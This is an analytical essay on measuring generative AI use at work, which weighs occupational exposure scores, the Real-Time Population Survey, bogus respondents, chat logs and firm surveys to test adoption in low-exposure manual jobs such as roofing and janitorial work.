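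The time-saving threshold is just as arbitrary as the choice of model. Henseke and colleagues counted a task as exposed if AI could save at least 25% of the time, rather than 50%, and found that 94% of British jobs had some exposure in 2023–24. With a low enough threshold, every job is exposed to some degree, and jobs can only be ranked from less to more exposed.

### Is the technology general, or was the score wrong?

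Suppose a survey finds that 20% of roofers use generative AI for work. The technology may be useful even in a job that suits it badly, which is what the test is meant to detect. Or roofing may suit it better than the raters thought, in which case roofers were a poor test case and we can learn little from their use about the jobs that are actually least exposed.

The lowest-scoring occupations come from the extreme end of a noisy ranking, so they are likely to include some that raters underrated as well as some for which AI really can do little. Suppose 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. If the average score is 0.30, an occupation that scores 0.05 has an expected true exposure of 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.125, which is still low but two and a half times the published figure. If researchers average two scores with independent errors, the share that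 reflects real differences rises to about 82%, and the expected true exposure of a job that averages 0.05 falls to 0.09.

This is the argument for requiring a low rank on several scores. The table shows how some candidate occupations rank on four of them. A dash means the occupation is not on that score's list.

| Occupation | Eloundou: no exposed task | Wang: ten lowest | Microsoft: forty lowest | Dominski: ten smallest rises |
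|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | Yes | 0.041 | 0.018 | 9.0 points |
| Construction helpers | Yes (several trades) | 0.052 (carpenters') | 0.010 (roofers') | 11.1 points |
| Pile-driver operators | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Cement masons | Yes | – | 0.015 | 9.5 points |
| Roofers | – | – | 0.009 | 9.5 points |
| Housekeepers | – | – | 0.008 | 11.4 points |
| Nuclear technicians | – | 0.042 | – | – |
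| Oral surgeons | – | – | 0.026 | – |

Dishwashers and construction helpers are on all four lists, so they make better test cases than roofers. Nuclear technicians and oral surgeons are each on only one and should probably be left out. The lists differ in length, and Dominski's uses broader occupation groups, so absence from a list is weaker evidence than presence on one. The Microsoft column is useful for comparison but shouldn't decide which occupations go into the test, because it already reflects AI use.

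The four scores are also not fully independent. Three of them start from O*NET's lists of work and all four rely on language models to some extent, so they could easily have the same gaps. If O*NET leaves out the messages a dishwasher exchanges with a manager about shifts, those three scores will leave them out too. Felten's abilities score would be a useful addition because it doesn't use task lists.

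A strict rule also leaves few people to survey. Seven of the ten occupations with the smallest rises in Dominski's study, including dishwashers and roofers, have no adoption rate in the surveys by Bick and colleagues. Researchers would have to pool several such jobs into one group and choose the group before seeing the results.

How workers use AI is at least as informative as their occupation's exposure ranking. If roofers use a chatbot to price jobs, this is real use in a low-exposure occupation, but the score was right, because estimating was the exposed task in an otherwise unexposed job. If they use it to write to customers, the task list was incomplete because it omits correspondence. This use is evidence of generality, but only of the limited kind that an ordinary office tool would also show. If they photograph a leak and ask what is causing it, AI is helping with core work that the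 2023 raters would probably have called unexposed, and the label is out of date.

To replace outdated exposure scores, researchers would have to rescore every occupation under the same rules, not just those with surprisingly high use. Even then, a newer model's training data may include articles about roofers using ChatGPT, which could lead it to rate roofing higher. The 2023 scores are out of date but don't have this problem. Occupations at the bottom of both an old and a new ranking are the safest choice, because any use found there can't easily be attributed to outdated scores or hindsight.

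Errors in the exposure scores can also strengthen the case that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. If a few low-ranked jobs turn out to suit AI, the ranking was wrong about those jobs, and researchers can test jobs ranked lower still. But if AI turned out to help with the core work of every job at the bottom, from dishwashing to pile-driving, there would be no low-exposure occupations left to test. The scores would have failed completely, and the claim that generative AI is useful across the whole economy would be much stronger.

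## Measuring who uses generative AI at work

Measuring generative AI use among dishwashers or carpenters' helpers requires surveying a great many workers, because few people in any national sample do those jobs. Bick and colleagues base their published adoption rates on the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020 and has covered generative AI since 2024. It is probably the best source for testing low-exposure occupations, but it is least reliable for small manual ones, so its design matters more here than for a national average.

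### From a panel member to an adoption rate

Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, fields the survey every quarter and collects about 5,000 responses each time. It recruits respondents from a panel of some 15 million people who signed up online, and pays them roughly $1.65 to $2.75 each. The panel is not a random sample of the country, so Qualtrics targets its invitations to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity, education, marital status, income and region.

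Bick and colleagues then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the household survey that the US government uses to measure employment. In that survey, 32% of employed people have no education beyond high school, compared with 27% of employed respondents in the online survey. Weighting on education alone would therefore count each online respondent in that group about 1.2 times. The weights also match the mix of broad occupation groups, but not of detailed occupations. Weighting also can't change which members of an occupation joined the panel, and a roofer who takes online surveys for two dollars is probably more at ease with a chatbot than one who doesn't.

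Before the questions on AI, respondents read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney as examples. Employed respondents then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Bick and colleagues modelled the wording on a question about computers that the Current Population Survey introduced in 1984. Their question doesn't specify a time period, so someone who used ChatGPT for work once, months ago, could honestly answer yes or no.

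Respondents type their job title into a box that suggests matches from a list of more than 40,000. About 40% pick a suggestion. For the rest, software uses the job title and industry to propose the five most likely official occupations. About 4% of all workers reject all five, and Bick and colleagues drop them from the sample.

Since August 2025 the survey has also covered tasks. O*NET breaks work into 2,040 detailed activities, too many to ask about, so each respondent sees only the ten that O*NET rates most important for their occupation. Respondents tick the ones they perform (4.7 on average), and those who use generative AI then tick the ones it regularly helps with. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use AI for it.

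The ten tasks can leave out uses such as a roofer's emails to customers. The question about the job covers them, so the occupation's adoption rate is the better measure for this test.

### Checks against other data

The four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 include 13,920 workers with a usable occupation. Before weighting, the sizes of the 22 broad occupation groups correlate at 0.85 with those in the official survey. Weighting raises this to 1.00, but only because the weights are designed to match those groups. Industry is a better check because the weights don't use it, and its correlation rises from 0.86 to 0.94. Earnings, working hours, job tenure and working from home also agree well with government surveys. College subjects match less well, with a correlation of 0.73 before weighting. Graduates in computing, mathematics and statistics are the most overrepresented, which could raise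 measured adoption, though mostly in jobs near the top of the exposure ranking.

In December 2024, Bick and colleagues asked their AI questions in the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which uses a different online panel, and found very similar adoption rates. That is reassuring, but both panels consist of volunteers and could share an error. Bick and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT use are also close to those from a survey that recruited people at randomly chosen addresses, including some without internet access.

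All of these comparisons use national figures. If workers in the least exposed jobs make up 5% of the workforce and the survey overstates their adoption by ten percentage points, the national rate is overstated by only half a point, which is too small to notice when comparing national rates.

Adoption rates by occupation are fairly stable from one wave to the next, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.84. But Bick and colleagues calculated these correlations only for occupations with at least ten respondents in every wave, and so at least 40 across the four, while their rankings include occupations with as few as 20. The correlations therefore provide no evidence of stability for the ranked occupations with the fewest respondents.

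### Why surveys disagree

In American surveys from the first half of 2026, the share of workers using AI ranges from 28% to 55%. Most of the difference probably comes from what each survey counts as use.

| Survey | What counts as use | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau household survey, March | Has used AI for at least one of 11 work tasks | 55% |
| Gallup, February | Used AI at work at least a few times in the past year | 50% |
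| Real-Time Population Survey, May | Uses generative AI for the job | 45% |
| Census Bureau household survey, March | As above, and used AI in the past week | About 39% |
| Gallup, February | Uses AI weekly | 28% |

Estimates of AI use at work depend heavily on the time period a question covers. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of the workers who had used AI on the job had not done so in the previous week, so counting only that week's users cuts the share from 55% to about 39%. In the 2024 waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, only 14% of those who used generative AI for work had not done so in the previous week. Asking "do you use" in the present tense seems to discourage occasional users from saying yes, while asking whether people have ever used AI for any of 11 listed tasks reminds them of uses they might have forgotten.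 *AI at Work, Quantified*, which summarises the Gallup poll of 23,700 employees, puts annual use at half of all workers, so fewer than six in ten of those annual users use AI weekly.

Measured adoption also depends on how a survey defines AI. The Census Bureau describes AI as computer systems that perform tasks associated with human intelligence, and its examples include machine learning and voice recognition. A warehouse worker who speaks commands into a headset could count as an AI user under that definition but not under the narrower one in the Real-Time Population Survey. The narrower definition is the right one for a test of generative AI, and the broader one would overstate its use most in manual jobs.

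Even with a clear definition, surveys miss use that people don't notice. A worker who accepts an automatic suggestion while typing an email may not think of it as generative AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on adoption. That seems reasonable for office workers, who spend the day in software with AI built in. The lower bound is less reliable for janitors or painters, who have few occasions for unnoticed use and whose measured rates are low enough for a few false reports of use to matter.

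The other big difference is how the surveys recruit respondents. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed 2,021 people in March 2026 through a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from randomly selected addresses. Half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Epoch AI also cites an October 2025 report from the Pew Research Center that roughly one in five workers used AI on the job, less than half the 45% in the Real-Time Population Survey seven months later. Adoption was rising in between and the questions were different, so the gap doesn't measure the bias in online panels, but it is a good reason not to combine figures from different surveys in one trend.

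Mixing versions of the same survey can also mislead. Bick and colleagues originally put work adoption in August 2024 at 28%, but have since revised it to 33%. The revised series shows a rise of 12 points to 45% in May 2026, while comparing that 45% with the old figure gives a rise of 17.

### A floor for low rates

Some people on paid online panels answer without reading the questions, and they tend to say yes. Their answers could account for all of a 5% adoption estimate, though they would hardly affect an estimate of 45%.

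*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 60,000 interviews from six sources. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers or approved of everything. In the four sources that people could join by choice, 4% to 7% of interviews were bogus, compared with 1% in the two panels that recruited people by their address. The usual safeguards caught few bogus respondents, since 87% passed a check for answering too fast and 84% passed a question designed to catch inattentive people.

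Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports a more direct measure. Pew asked 11,114 people in an online sample about things that almost certainly did not apply to them. Six per cent said they used a social network that Pew had invented, 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker when only two of that type were built, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Nine per cent said they had received payments in 2023 from an agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen per cent said yes to at least one of the four.

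The Real-Time Population Survey should do better than Pew's sample, which had no screening and, as Pew Research Center notes, no demographic quotas. Bick and colleagues drop anyone who finishes in less than half the median time of a trial run or won't promise to give their best answers. They also use written answers to identify and remove apparent bots, and Qualtrics staff filter out responses that look suspicious, typically 1% to 3% of the total in 2024. Kennedy's results suggest that the speed check removes few bogus respondents, so the other measures have to remove most of them.

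If *f* is the share of non-users who wrongly say yes and *u* is the true adoption rate, the reported rate is

*r* = *u* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

The table gives the resulting *u* for two values of *f*. The first is near the middle of Kennedy's range for bogus interviews, and the second is the highest false-yes rate in Mercer's unscreened sample.

| Reported rate | True rate if 5% of non-users say yes | True rate if 10% do |
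|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 15% | 11% | 6% |
| 20% | 16% | 11% |
| 45% | 42% | 39% |

Ten per cent is a sensible, cautious floor for this survey. A few occupations report lower rates, which would be unlikely if one in ten non-users in every occupation wrongly said they used generative AI. A rate below 10% shouldn't count as evidence of adoption, but it isn't evidence against adoption either, since the true rate could easily be 5%.

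Because of sampling error, an occupation needs about 60 respondents before the whole 95% confidence interval around a reported rate of 20% lies above the floor. At a reported rate of 15%, it needs nearly 200. Researchers can survey that many janitors or fast-food workers, but for most of the occupations ranked lowest for exposure they would have to pool several jobs.

Bogus respondents also make up a larger share of some groups than others, and weights make the problem worse if they count those respondents more heavily. In an experiment in February 2022, Pew Research Center asked online volunteers whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Two per cent of non-Hispanic respondents said yes, compared with 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Most of the 24% probably had no such licence, and many were probably not Hispanic.

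Estimates for occupations could be distorted in the same way. If 5% of 14,000 workers are bogus, and those 700 people claim jobs spread evenly across 350 occupations, each occupation gets two of them. Those two make up 0.5% of an occupation with 400 respondents and 10% of one with 20. Mercer also found that the impossible questions flagged men more often than women, and people who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic especially often. Construction has many young, male and Hispanic workers, so false answers are likely to be concentrated there.

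### The construction equipment operators

Bick and colleagues report that, in the pooled waves, 60.7% of construction equipment operators, who drive machines such as bulldozers and excavators, said they used generative AI for work. The expected rate based on Eloundou's ζ score was 19.5%. The gap of 41.2 points is the largest positive one in the survey. If the 60.7% figure is right, it is strong evidence for the general-purpose claim, because the job is manual and has a low exposure score.

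Bick and colleagues report only that their sample includes at least 20 operators. With 20 respondents, the standard error of a 60.7% rate is √(0.607 × 0.393 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 82%. Weighting widens the interval, because a few people with large weights can dominate a small group. If weighting leaves the equivalent of 14 respondents, the interval is 35% to 86%. The sample may well include more than 20 operators. If they make up 0.25% of American workers, it would contain about 35, and the unweighted interval would be 45% to 77%.

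Even the widest of these ranges excludes 19.5%. If that were the true rate, the chance of 12 or more of 20 operators answering yes would be less than one in 10,000, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result, even for the most extreme of a few hundred occupations.

Chance probably did exaggerate the gap, though. Bick and colleagues list the ten occupations that most exceed their predicted rates, and occupations with large chance errors are more likely to appear on such a list, as they are at the bottom of an exposure ranking. Suppose real differences from the prediction have a standard deviation of 12 points across occupations and sampling error has a standard deviation of 11. Real differences then make up 54% of the variance (144/265), and the best estimate of the operators' true gap is 54% of 41.2 points, or about 22 points, which implies an adoption rate of 42%. With 35 respondents,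 the same calculation gives a rate of about 47%.

Some people in this group may not operate construction equipment. The official occupation includes "operating engineers", the traditional trade name for people who drive heavy machinery. An engineer with a desk job at a building firm who types "operations engineer" could easily end up in this group by choosing the wrong suggestion. But miscoding can't account for the whole gap. If the adoption rate were 75% among miscoded people and 19.5% among real operators, three-quarters of the group would have to be miscoded to produce 60.7%. Bogus respondents would have to make up half the group to account for all the extra yes answers.

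A combination of errors is more plausible. Suppose four of 20 respondents are really desk engineers, three of whom use AI, and three others are bogus and answer yes to everything. If four of the 13 real operators use AI, that makes ten yes answers. Two more by chance would bring the total to 12, or 60%, even though only about 30% of real operators use AI.

There are also reasons to think that some of the adoption is real. Bick and colleagues point out that workers in the jobs that most exceed their predicted rates tend to have a lot of autonomy, which makes it easier to try a new tool. Those jobs include several other practical occupations, among them repairers of office machines and industrial electronics. Operators may well use generative AI more than their exposure score suggests, but the 60.7% estimate is too fragile to count for much in the test. Knowing how many operators were in each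 wave, and what they said they used AI for, would help more than another calculation.

### What chat logs leave out

AI companies' logs record what people typed, so they avoid the faulty memories and false answers that can affect surveys. But each company's logs cover only its own users. If they contain 500 conversations about roofing, the adoption rate among roofers can't be calculated without knowing how many roofers there are and how many of them had no conversations.

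Bick and colleagues show why chat counts are a poor guide to adoption, even when comparing just two tasks. The count for a task depends on how many workers do it, what share of them use AI for it, and how many chats each user has. If 500 people write reports, 10% of them use AI, and each user has five chats, the log contains 250 chats about reports. If 50 people write code, 60% of them use AI, and each user has five chats, the log contains 150 chats about code. The log has more chats about reports, although adoption is six times higher for coding.

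The companies also usually don't know the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a research project. O*NET treats that work as part of researching a topic in one's field, but software that classifies it from the conversation alone may label it data analysis, which O*NET does not list for economics professors. Over 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity.

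This distortion is especially damaging for a test on low-exposure occupations. If a roofer asks ChatGPT to tidy up a price quote, the conversation would probably be counted under editing too. Researchers who then infer occupations from activities would credit it to editors and similar workers instead of roofers. Chat logs could therefore show almost no use in manual jobs even if it were common.

Bick and colleagues compared their survey with datasets from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. (Google has done a similar exercise for Gemini but has not released the data by task.) For each source, they calculated the share of all AI use that went to each of 332 work activities, then correlated the shares across sources. Every correlation was below 0.4.

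| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude | | | 0.08 |

The chat datasets differ from one another about as much as they differ from the survey, partly because the companies count differently. OpenAI classifies single messages, Anthropic classifies whole conversations, and Microsoft can divide one conversation among several activities. The OpenAI and Anthropic datasets also exclude employer accounts, so they miss workers who use AI only through those accounts.

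A few very common activities also account for much of the disagreement, with a single activity contributing between 50% and 64% of the squared difference between the survey and each chat dataset. The survey and the chat datasets agree more on how activities rank than on their exact shares, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.57 between the rankings. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 activities into 37 broader ones, the survey's correlation rose to 0.54 with both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 with Copilot.

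None of this proves that the survey is right. Its largest activity accounts for 4.1% of AI use, compared with 15% to 23% in the chat data, but that difference is partly due to the survey's design. Respondents can only choose from ten activities tied to their own occupation, so the survey can't record editing by people in jobs where O*NET doesn't list it. A separate survey by Epoch AI, which is a useful check on the task rates, found that 57% of workers who design systems and software use AI for it, close to the 59.5% that Bick and colleagues report for designing integrated computer systems.

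The logs are better for studying what AI users ask for, which they record in far more detail than a survey can. To find out whether anyone in a low-exposure occupation uses AI at all, researchers need to survey people who might not use it.

### Counting firms instead of workers

The other widely quoted figures on AI adoption come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which questions firms every two weeks. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. This is less than half the 45% in the Real-Time Population Survey, but both figures could be correct because that survey counts workers rather than businesses.

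Adoption rates for firms and workers differ partly because a large firm employs many people but counts only once in the firm rate. For example, if one firm has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and only the large firm uses AI, the firm rate is 10%. If 400 of its employees use AI, the worker rate is 40%.

Employees also use tools that their employers don't know about. A roofing firm may truthfully report that it has no AI while two of its roofers write their quotes with ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues noted this kind of use in their 2024 study, when the Census Bureau estimated that only 5.4% of firms used generative AI. They compared it to what office workers did in the early 2010s, when those frustrated with their company's software signed up for online file storage themselves.

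Firm counts can also overstate adoption in low-exposure occupations. A roofing firm where only the office staff use AI still adds to the adoption rate for construction, but it is not evidence that roofers use AI. The Census Bureau's newer supplement, the basis of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, adds questions about business functions and workers' tasks, which help show where in a firm AI is used. But firms still provide the answers, and an adoption rate for roofers requires counting how many roofers use AI.

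## Reading the results: adoption in low-exposure occupations

In May 2026, 33.9% of American construction and extraction workers and 37.9% of production workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish these rates quarterly in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database. Both rates are well above half the national average of 45%, so generative AI would pass the strictest of the relative standards. But the rates vary a lot between survey waves, and both groups include jobs much better suited to AI than roofing.

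### Broad groups of manual workers

The table shows the construction series alongside the series that Bick and colleagues publish for production workers and for personal care and service workers. The last group includes hairdressers, childcare workers and animal caretakers. It is narrower than the "personal services" group in the 2024 study, which had an adoption rate of 12.5%.

| Wave | Construction and extraction | Production | Personal care and service |
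|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43.4% | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| November 2024 | 27.3% | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| February 2025 | 31.1% | 23.8% | 43.3% |
| May 2025 | 32.4% | 36.6% | 14.6% |
| August 2025 | 31.4% | 38.5% | 19.8% |
| November 2025 | 29.8% | 28.4% | 21.8% |
| February 2026 | 38.5% | 38.9% | 37.3% |
| May 2026 | 33.9% | 37.9% | 20.8% |

In the personal care series from Bick and colleagues, adoption more than doubled in the three months to February 2025 and then fell by two-thirds in the next three. This surely doesn't reflect real changes in chatbot use among hairdressers and childcare workers, and ordinary sampling error is too small to explain the rise. If 100 of the roughly 3,500 workers in each wave were in this group and its true adoption rate was 20%, the standard error of the difference between two waves would be 5.7 percentage points, but the rise was 25.5 points. A few respondents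 with very large survey weights or a batch of bogus respondents could have caused it.

Adoption in construction was highest in the first wave, August 2024, so it fell by 9 points if the series starts there but rose by 7 if it starts three months later. The rates in all three groups also rose by 9 to 15 points in February 2026 and then fell. Because different people answer in each group, the joint rise suggests that something about that wave, perhaps its mix of panel members, pushed the answers up.

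Averages over four waves are much steadier than single-wave figures. In construction, adoption averaged 33.5% in the first four waves and 33.4% in the last four. Among production workers it rose from 28.4% to 35.9%, and in personal care from 22.5% to 24.9%. Even if 10% of non-users wrongly reported using generative AI, true adoption in the last four waves would be about 26% in construction, 29% in production and 17% in personal care.

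Some of these users don't do manual work. The official construction group includes site supervisors and building inspectors, and the production group includes factory supervisors, all of whom write reports. The construction group excludes office staff at building firms, but the series that Bick and colleagues publish for construction as an industry includes them, so the industry rate is the wrong one for this test. It was 43.5% in May 2026, nearly 10 points above the 33.9% rate for construction occupations, and it was also higher in each of the four previous waves. If six in ten people in the industry had construction occupations and used AI at the 33.9% rate, 58% of everyone else in the industry would have to use it to produce the industry figure.

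### Janitors, stockers and housekeepers

Bick and colleagues pooled the four waves from August 2025 to May 2026 to estimate adoption rates for individual occupations. The table gives their rates for some manual and service jobs, with a correction for false answers in the last column.

| Work | Occupation | Reported rate | True rate if 5% of non-users say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs | 55.9% | 54% |
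| | Stockers and order fillers | 14.8% | 10% |
| Food service | Food preparation and serving supervisors | 26.2% | 22% |
| | Fast food and counter workers | 11.3% | 7% |
| Cleaning | Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 49.0% | 46% |
| | Janitors and building cleaners | 13.8% | 9% |
| | Maids and housekeepers | 11.3% | 7% |
| Building and repair | General maintenance workers | 11.2% | 7% |
| | Painters and paperhangers | 10.4% | 6% |
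| Personal care | Animal caretakers | 5.3% | 0% |

Farm workers are missing because the survey reaches so few of them. Bick and colleagues even merge farming, fishing and forestry with construction when they calculate weights.

The high rates in the table are probably the least reliable. Laundry workers and housekeepers do similar work, yet their reported adoption differs by 38 points. Laundry is a small occupation, so its rate could be based on little more than the minimum of 20 respondents. It also appears on the same list of extreme results as construction equipment operators. The rate for shuttle drivers is more believable, since Bick and colleagues mention directions as something AI can help with after little training, but more than half still seems high.

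The low rates come from bigger occupations. If the survey includes about 200 janitors, the 95% confidence interval around their 13.8% runs from 9% to 19%. False answers are a larger worry than sampling error, but the receptionists' answers roughly limit how common they could be. Only 7.6% of receptionists reported using generative AI, so their false-yes rate could not be much above 7.6% even if every yes was false. At that rate, true adoption would be 7.8% among stockers, 6.7% among janitors and 4.0% among housekeepers. This limit may be too low for building trades, where false answers are probably more common.

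Among the occupations Bick and colleagues could measure, those with adoption above 20% account for just over 80% of employment, and those with adoption above 10% account for about 99%. This is the best evidence that use is widespread. But the calculation leaves out every occupation with fewer than 20 respondents, including low-exposure jobs central to the test, such as dishwashers and roofers. The results therefore describe most of the workforce well but are a poor guide to adoption in the least exposed occupations.

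### The rate at the lowest exposure

The test depends on how much adoption remains where exposure is lowest. A correlation measures only how closely exposure and adoption move together, so an exposure score could predict adoption almost perfectly and still leave the test undecided. The correlations still show which scores are worth using. R² in the table is the share of the variation in adoption across occupations that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for.

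| Exposure score | Correlation with adoption | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Eloundou, α (chatbot alone) | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Webb | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Eloundou, β | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Eloundou, ζ (with extra software) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Felten | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Felten's score, which ranks jobs by the abilities they need and dates from before ChatGPT, predicts adoption slightly better than the one made for language models. The score from Brynjolfsson and co-authors barely predicts adoption, so using it to pick low-exposure occupations would be close to picking at random. Its weak performance fits the finding by Dominski and colleagues that exposure to older machine learning doesn't explain who uses generative AI.

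To find the adoption rate at the lowest exposure, it helps to look at the line that Bick and colleagues fitted through the occupations using ζ. They don't report where the line starts, but they list the rates on it for the 20 occupations furthest from it. The highest, 61.0%, appears four times, for jobs as different as customer service representatives and operations research analysts. That would happen if all four had the maximum score of 1. If *a* is the rate at zero exposure, the line is then

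predicted rate = *a* + (61.0 − *a*) × ζ.

The lowest adoption rate listed is 19.5%, for construction equipment operators. The fitted adoption rate in an occupation with no exposed tasks, *a*, is 19.5% if these operators' exposure score is 0, 17.3% if it is 0.05, and 14.9% if it is 0.10. So *a* is probably between 15% and 20%, or between 10% and 15% if 5% of non-users wrongly report using generative AI.

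This estimate may be somewhat too high. Janitors, housekeepers, painters and fast-food workers all have reported rates below 15%, so the line overstates adoption in several of the largest manual occupations. The straight line is fitted to all the jobs at once, and a few suspiciously high rates, such as the one for laundry workers, pull up its lower end. For the large low-exposure occupations, the reported rates of 10% to 15% are a better guide.

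Exposure also does little to predict which individuals use AI. A worker's detailed occupation accounts for only 17.6% of the variation in use, and the ζ score for about 8%. The janitors who use a chatbot may differ from other janitors mainly in how easy they find it, in which case their adoption is better evidence of ease of use than of large gains.

### Exposed jobs with low use

Receptionists answer enquiries, take messages and make bookings, and their ζ score implies that 54.0% of them should use generative AI. The actual rate is 7.6%, lower than the rate for janitors. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the implied and actual rates, since with 90 respondents the confidence interval would run from about 3% to 15%.

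Animal caretakers, the only other occupation with adoption below 10%, are not low-exposure by this score either, because the line puts them at 30.6%. So the two occupations with the lowest adoption rates in the survey are both ones where AI should have been fairly useful.

| Occupation | Actual adoption | Predicted from ζ |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Medical secretaries | 16.8% | 61.0% |
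| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Operations research analysts | 33.0% | 61.0% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

Bick and colleagues explain these gaps with the adoption costs in their model, such as missing skills and limits on sharing confidential data. Clerical workers may also have standardised procedures and little reason to try AI, and people in medicine and care may worry about liability. Workers with more autonomy face fewer of these barriers and may gain more from finishing their work faster. Bick and colleagues present these explanations as plausible and say their data don't let them study most of these factors directly. They do test whether experience with AI on one task makes people more likely to use it for others.

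The results fit some of the explanations better than others. Privacy and liability could explain low use in medical work, where only 4.2% of those who evaluate patients' conditions use AI for it, against a predicted 17.9%. But special education teachers also handle sensitive records, and they use AI far more than predicted. Adoption for legal research is 50.1%, against a predicted 27.8%, although lawyers have strict duties of confidentiality. A lack of skills probably doesn't explain low use among operations research analysts, who build mathematical models for businesses. Autonomy fits the results best, since chief executives can decide which tools to use and receptionists usually can't.

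Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, tests autonomy more directly with the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, comparing 28,007 employees within the same broad occupations to see who is more likely to turn exposure into use. Control over the order, method and speed of one's tasks strengthened the link between exposure and adoption when it was the only trait considered. This effect almost disappeared once the analysis included education, the complexity of the work and other traits. Having a degree and having a say in the organisation's decisions still strengthened the link. This supports the skills explanation and a version of the autonomy one, though people who have a say in decisions may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

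Pay may matter as well. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that adoption depends on whether AI does a task more cheaply than the worker, not only on whether it can do it. Suppose AI can draft a reply to a client for $2, including the time spent checking it. The task is equally exposed in both jobs, but a lawyer whose time on the reply would cost $30 gains by using AI, while a receptionist whose time would cost $1.50 does not.

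Using a representative survey of German employees, Lindenlaub and colleagues found only a weak relationship between prominent exposure scores and reported AI use. Exposure alone explained 14% of the variation in adoption across German occupations, while an index based on their theory explained almost 60%. The comparison favors the index because they infer part of AI's cost for each task from who adopts it, so the index already contains some of the information it is supposed to explain.

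Employers also affect use in exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 and found that even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% had used one at work. Where employers encouraged use and supplied tools and training, the figure was 93%. But the survey covers only 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, chosen partly because a chatbot can save time on at least one of their tasks. It therefore can't show whether Danish workers in low-exposure occupations, such as cleaners, use AI.

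A worker survey may also miss some AI use in jobs such as reception. The ζ score counts tasks that AI could speed up with extra software, and an employer could install software such as an automated phone system that answers calls before they reach the desk. The receptionist would then truthfully say they don't use AI, even though AI would be doing part of the job.

If the ζ score is accurate for receptionists, barriers to adoption can keep usage low even when the potential gain is large. They may also prevent any smaller gains among janitors and housekeepers, many of whom have no desk and may not be free to use a phone during a shift. A low adoption rate in a manual job is therefore weaker evidence against the general-purpose claim than it first appears.

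### A second American survey

*AI at Work* (2026), a brief by the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports a June 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,533 American adults in the workforce. In the survey, 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers said they used AI at work at least monthly. If white-collar workers made up 60% of the two groups combined, the average would be about 41%, roughly twice the blue-collar rate.

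The blue-collar figure is lower than the 33.9% for construction workers and the 37.9% for production workers in the Real-Time Population Survey. Part of the difference may come from people who use AI less than once a month, and part from drivers and warehouse workers, whom researchers usually count as blue-collar. False answers in the online panel could also explain some of it. One in five blue-collar workers using AI every month would still be substantial adoption.

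Among workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree, half told Ipsos that they never use AI at work. Up to half therefore use it at least occasionally, which is a surprisingly large share, but the group mixes occupations and includes shop assistants and office clerks as well as cleaners. The published results also refer to AI in general, so some of these workers may have been thinking of older kinds of software.

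### Europe, Britain and Korea

The European survey that Henseke uses avoids the problem of volunteer panels. Interviewers met face to face with a random sample of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether workers used AI in their jobs that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT and similar products as examples. Overall, 12% said yes, and national rates ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

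Henseke then divided workers into fifths by the exposure of their occupation, with jobs such as refuse collection and food preparation at the bottom. Adoption was 1.5% in the least exposed fifth and nearly 25% in the most exposed. Since 1.5% is statistically distinguishable from zero, Henseke calls the result "consistent with the general-purpose character of generative AI".

That is a very lenient reading. The bottom fifth of the sample is about 7,300 people, so 1.5% is about 110 people, and about one mistaken yes in every 70 interviews would produce that many. The question would also count some software that only recommends things and doesn't generate anything. Even if all 110 answers are right, adoption in the bottom fifth is only an eighth of the average.

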